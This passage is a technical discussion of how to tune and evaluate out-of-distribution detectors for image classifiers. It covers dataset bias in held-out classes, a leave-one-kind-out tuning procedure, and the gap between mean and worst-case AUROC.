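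Another drawback is that the tuned networks differ from the deployed one. A cutoff that suits features learned from 80 classes may be too low or too high for features learned from 100. Expressing settings as percentiles of the familiar feature values, as VRA and PLF partly do, should reduce this risk. The engineer can also compare the best cutoff for each copy. If it is the 90th percentile for one and the 60th for another, there is little reason to trust their average on a third network. The engineer should always set the detector's threshold using the deployed network's scores on fresh familiar inputs.

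### From the engineer's bias to the dataset's

Choosing the held-out classes at random prevents the engineer from picking only the novelties that come to mind. Because the known and held-out classes come from the same collection, with the same cropping and compression, a detector also can't separate them by recognising the dataset, as the flexible detectors in Lee and Kang's experiments could.

The omitted classes are still limited to what somebody chose to collect for the dataset. CIFAR-10 contains six animals and four vehicles, so omitting an animal nearly always leaves other animals among the known classes. Even with five classes omitted, only 6 of the 252 possible choices remove all four vehicles. No choice produces anything like a handwritten digit or a blank image. ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog, so omitting classes at random creates novelties such as one more breed. The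 method therefore replaces the engineer's bias with the dataset's bias towards novelties close to the known classes, which is consistent with the method's losses on far novelties in ImageNet.

The dataset's bias is easier to examine than the engineer's, because anyone can list the classes and see what is missing. An engineer could also partly adjust it by omitting whole families, such as all the dogs or all the vehicles, so that the novel examples differ more from the remaining classes. Noise and shuffled patches can fill some of the remaining gap, since they are biased in the opposite direction.

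### Leaving out one kind of stand-in at a time

Each kind of stand-in has a different bias, so an engineer can test settings on one kind after choosing them on the others. Let $A_g(\phi)$ be the detector's AUROC on stand-ins of kind $g$ with settings $\phi$.

1. Prefer a detector with one or two settings, and keep a score with none, such as energy, for comparison.
2. Collect several kinds of stand-in, for example noise, adversarial images, shuffled patches, single held-out classes and held-out families. Three levels of noise count as one kind, because settings that suit one level will probably suit the others.
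3. For each kind $g$, choose the settings on all the other kinds, with equal weight for each:

$$\phi_{-g} = \arg\max_{\phi} \sum_{h \neq g} A_h(\phi)$$

4. Measure $A_g(\phi_{-g})$, the AUROC on the kind left out.
5. Report both the mean and the lowest of these values, next to the same two figures for the score with no settings.
6. If the tuned detector has a better mean and its lowest value is no worse, choose its final settings on all the kinds together. Otherwise use the score with no settings.

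In the earlier two-feature example, the fourth step would show that the detector tuned only on raised $x_1$ fails, if the engineer had thought to include inputs with raised $x_2$ as another kind.

The lowest value matters because a detector can have a good average and still fail completely on one dataset. *Exploring Inlier and Outlier Specification for Improved Medical OOD Detection*, a later version of the medical study, reports results separately for each novel dataset. A kidney-tissue classifier trained with the NDA outliers had an average AUROC of 81.1% over seven other image types. Its AUROC for retinal scans was 13.7%, so the detector usually rated a retinal scan as more familiar than real kidney tissue.

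The best tuning data can also depend on whether the mean or the worst case matters more. For VRA on the ImageNet ResNet-50, tuning on held-out classes gave a better mean than tuning on adversarial images (85.2% against 83.2%) but a lower worst case (70.7% against 72.6%). The mean is a reasonable guide for a system that sorts holiday photographs, but the worst case is safer where one undetected kind of novelty could cause serious harm.

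An engineer who has some real novel examples can add them to the stand-ins used for tuning, but some are worth keeping for a final test, as Feeney and colleagues did with their game objects. That test is the only step here that can show whether the stand-ins resembled real novelties.
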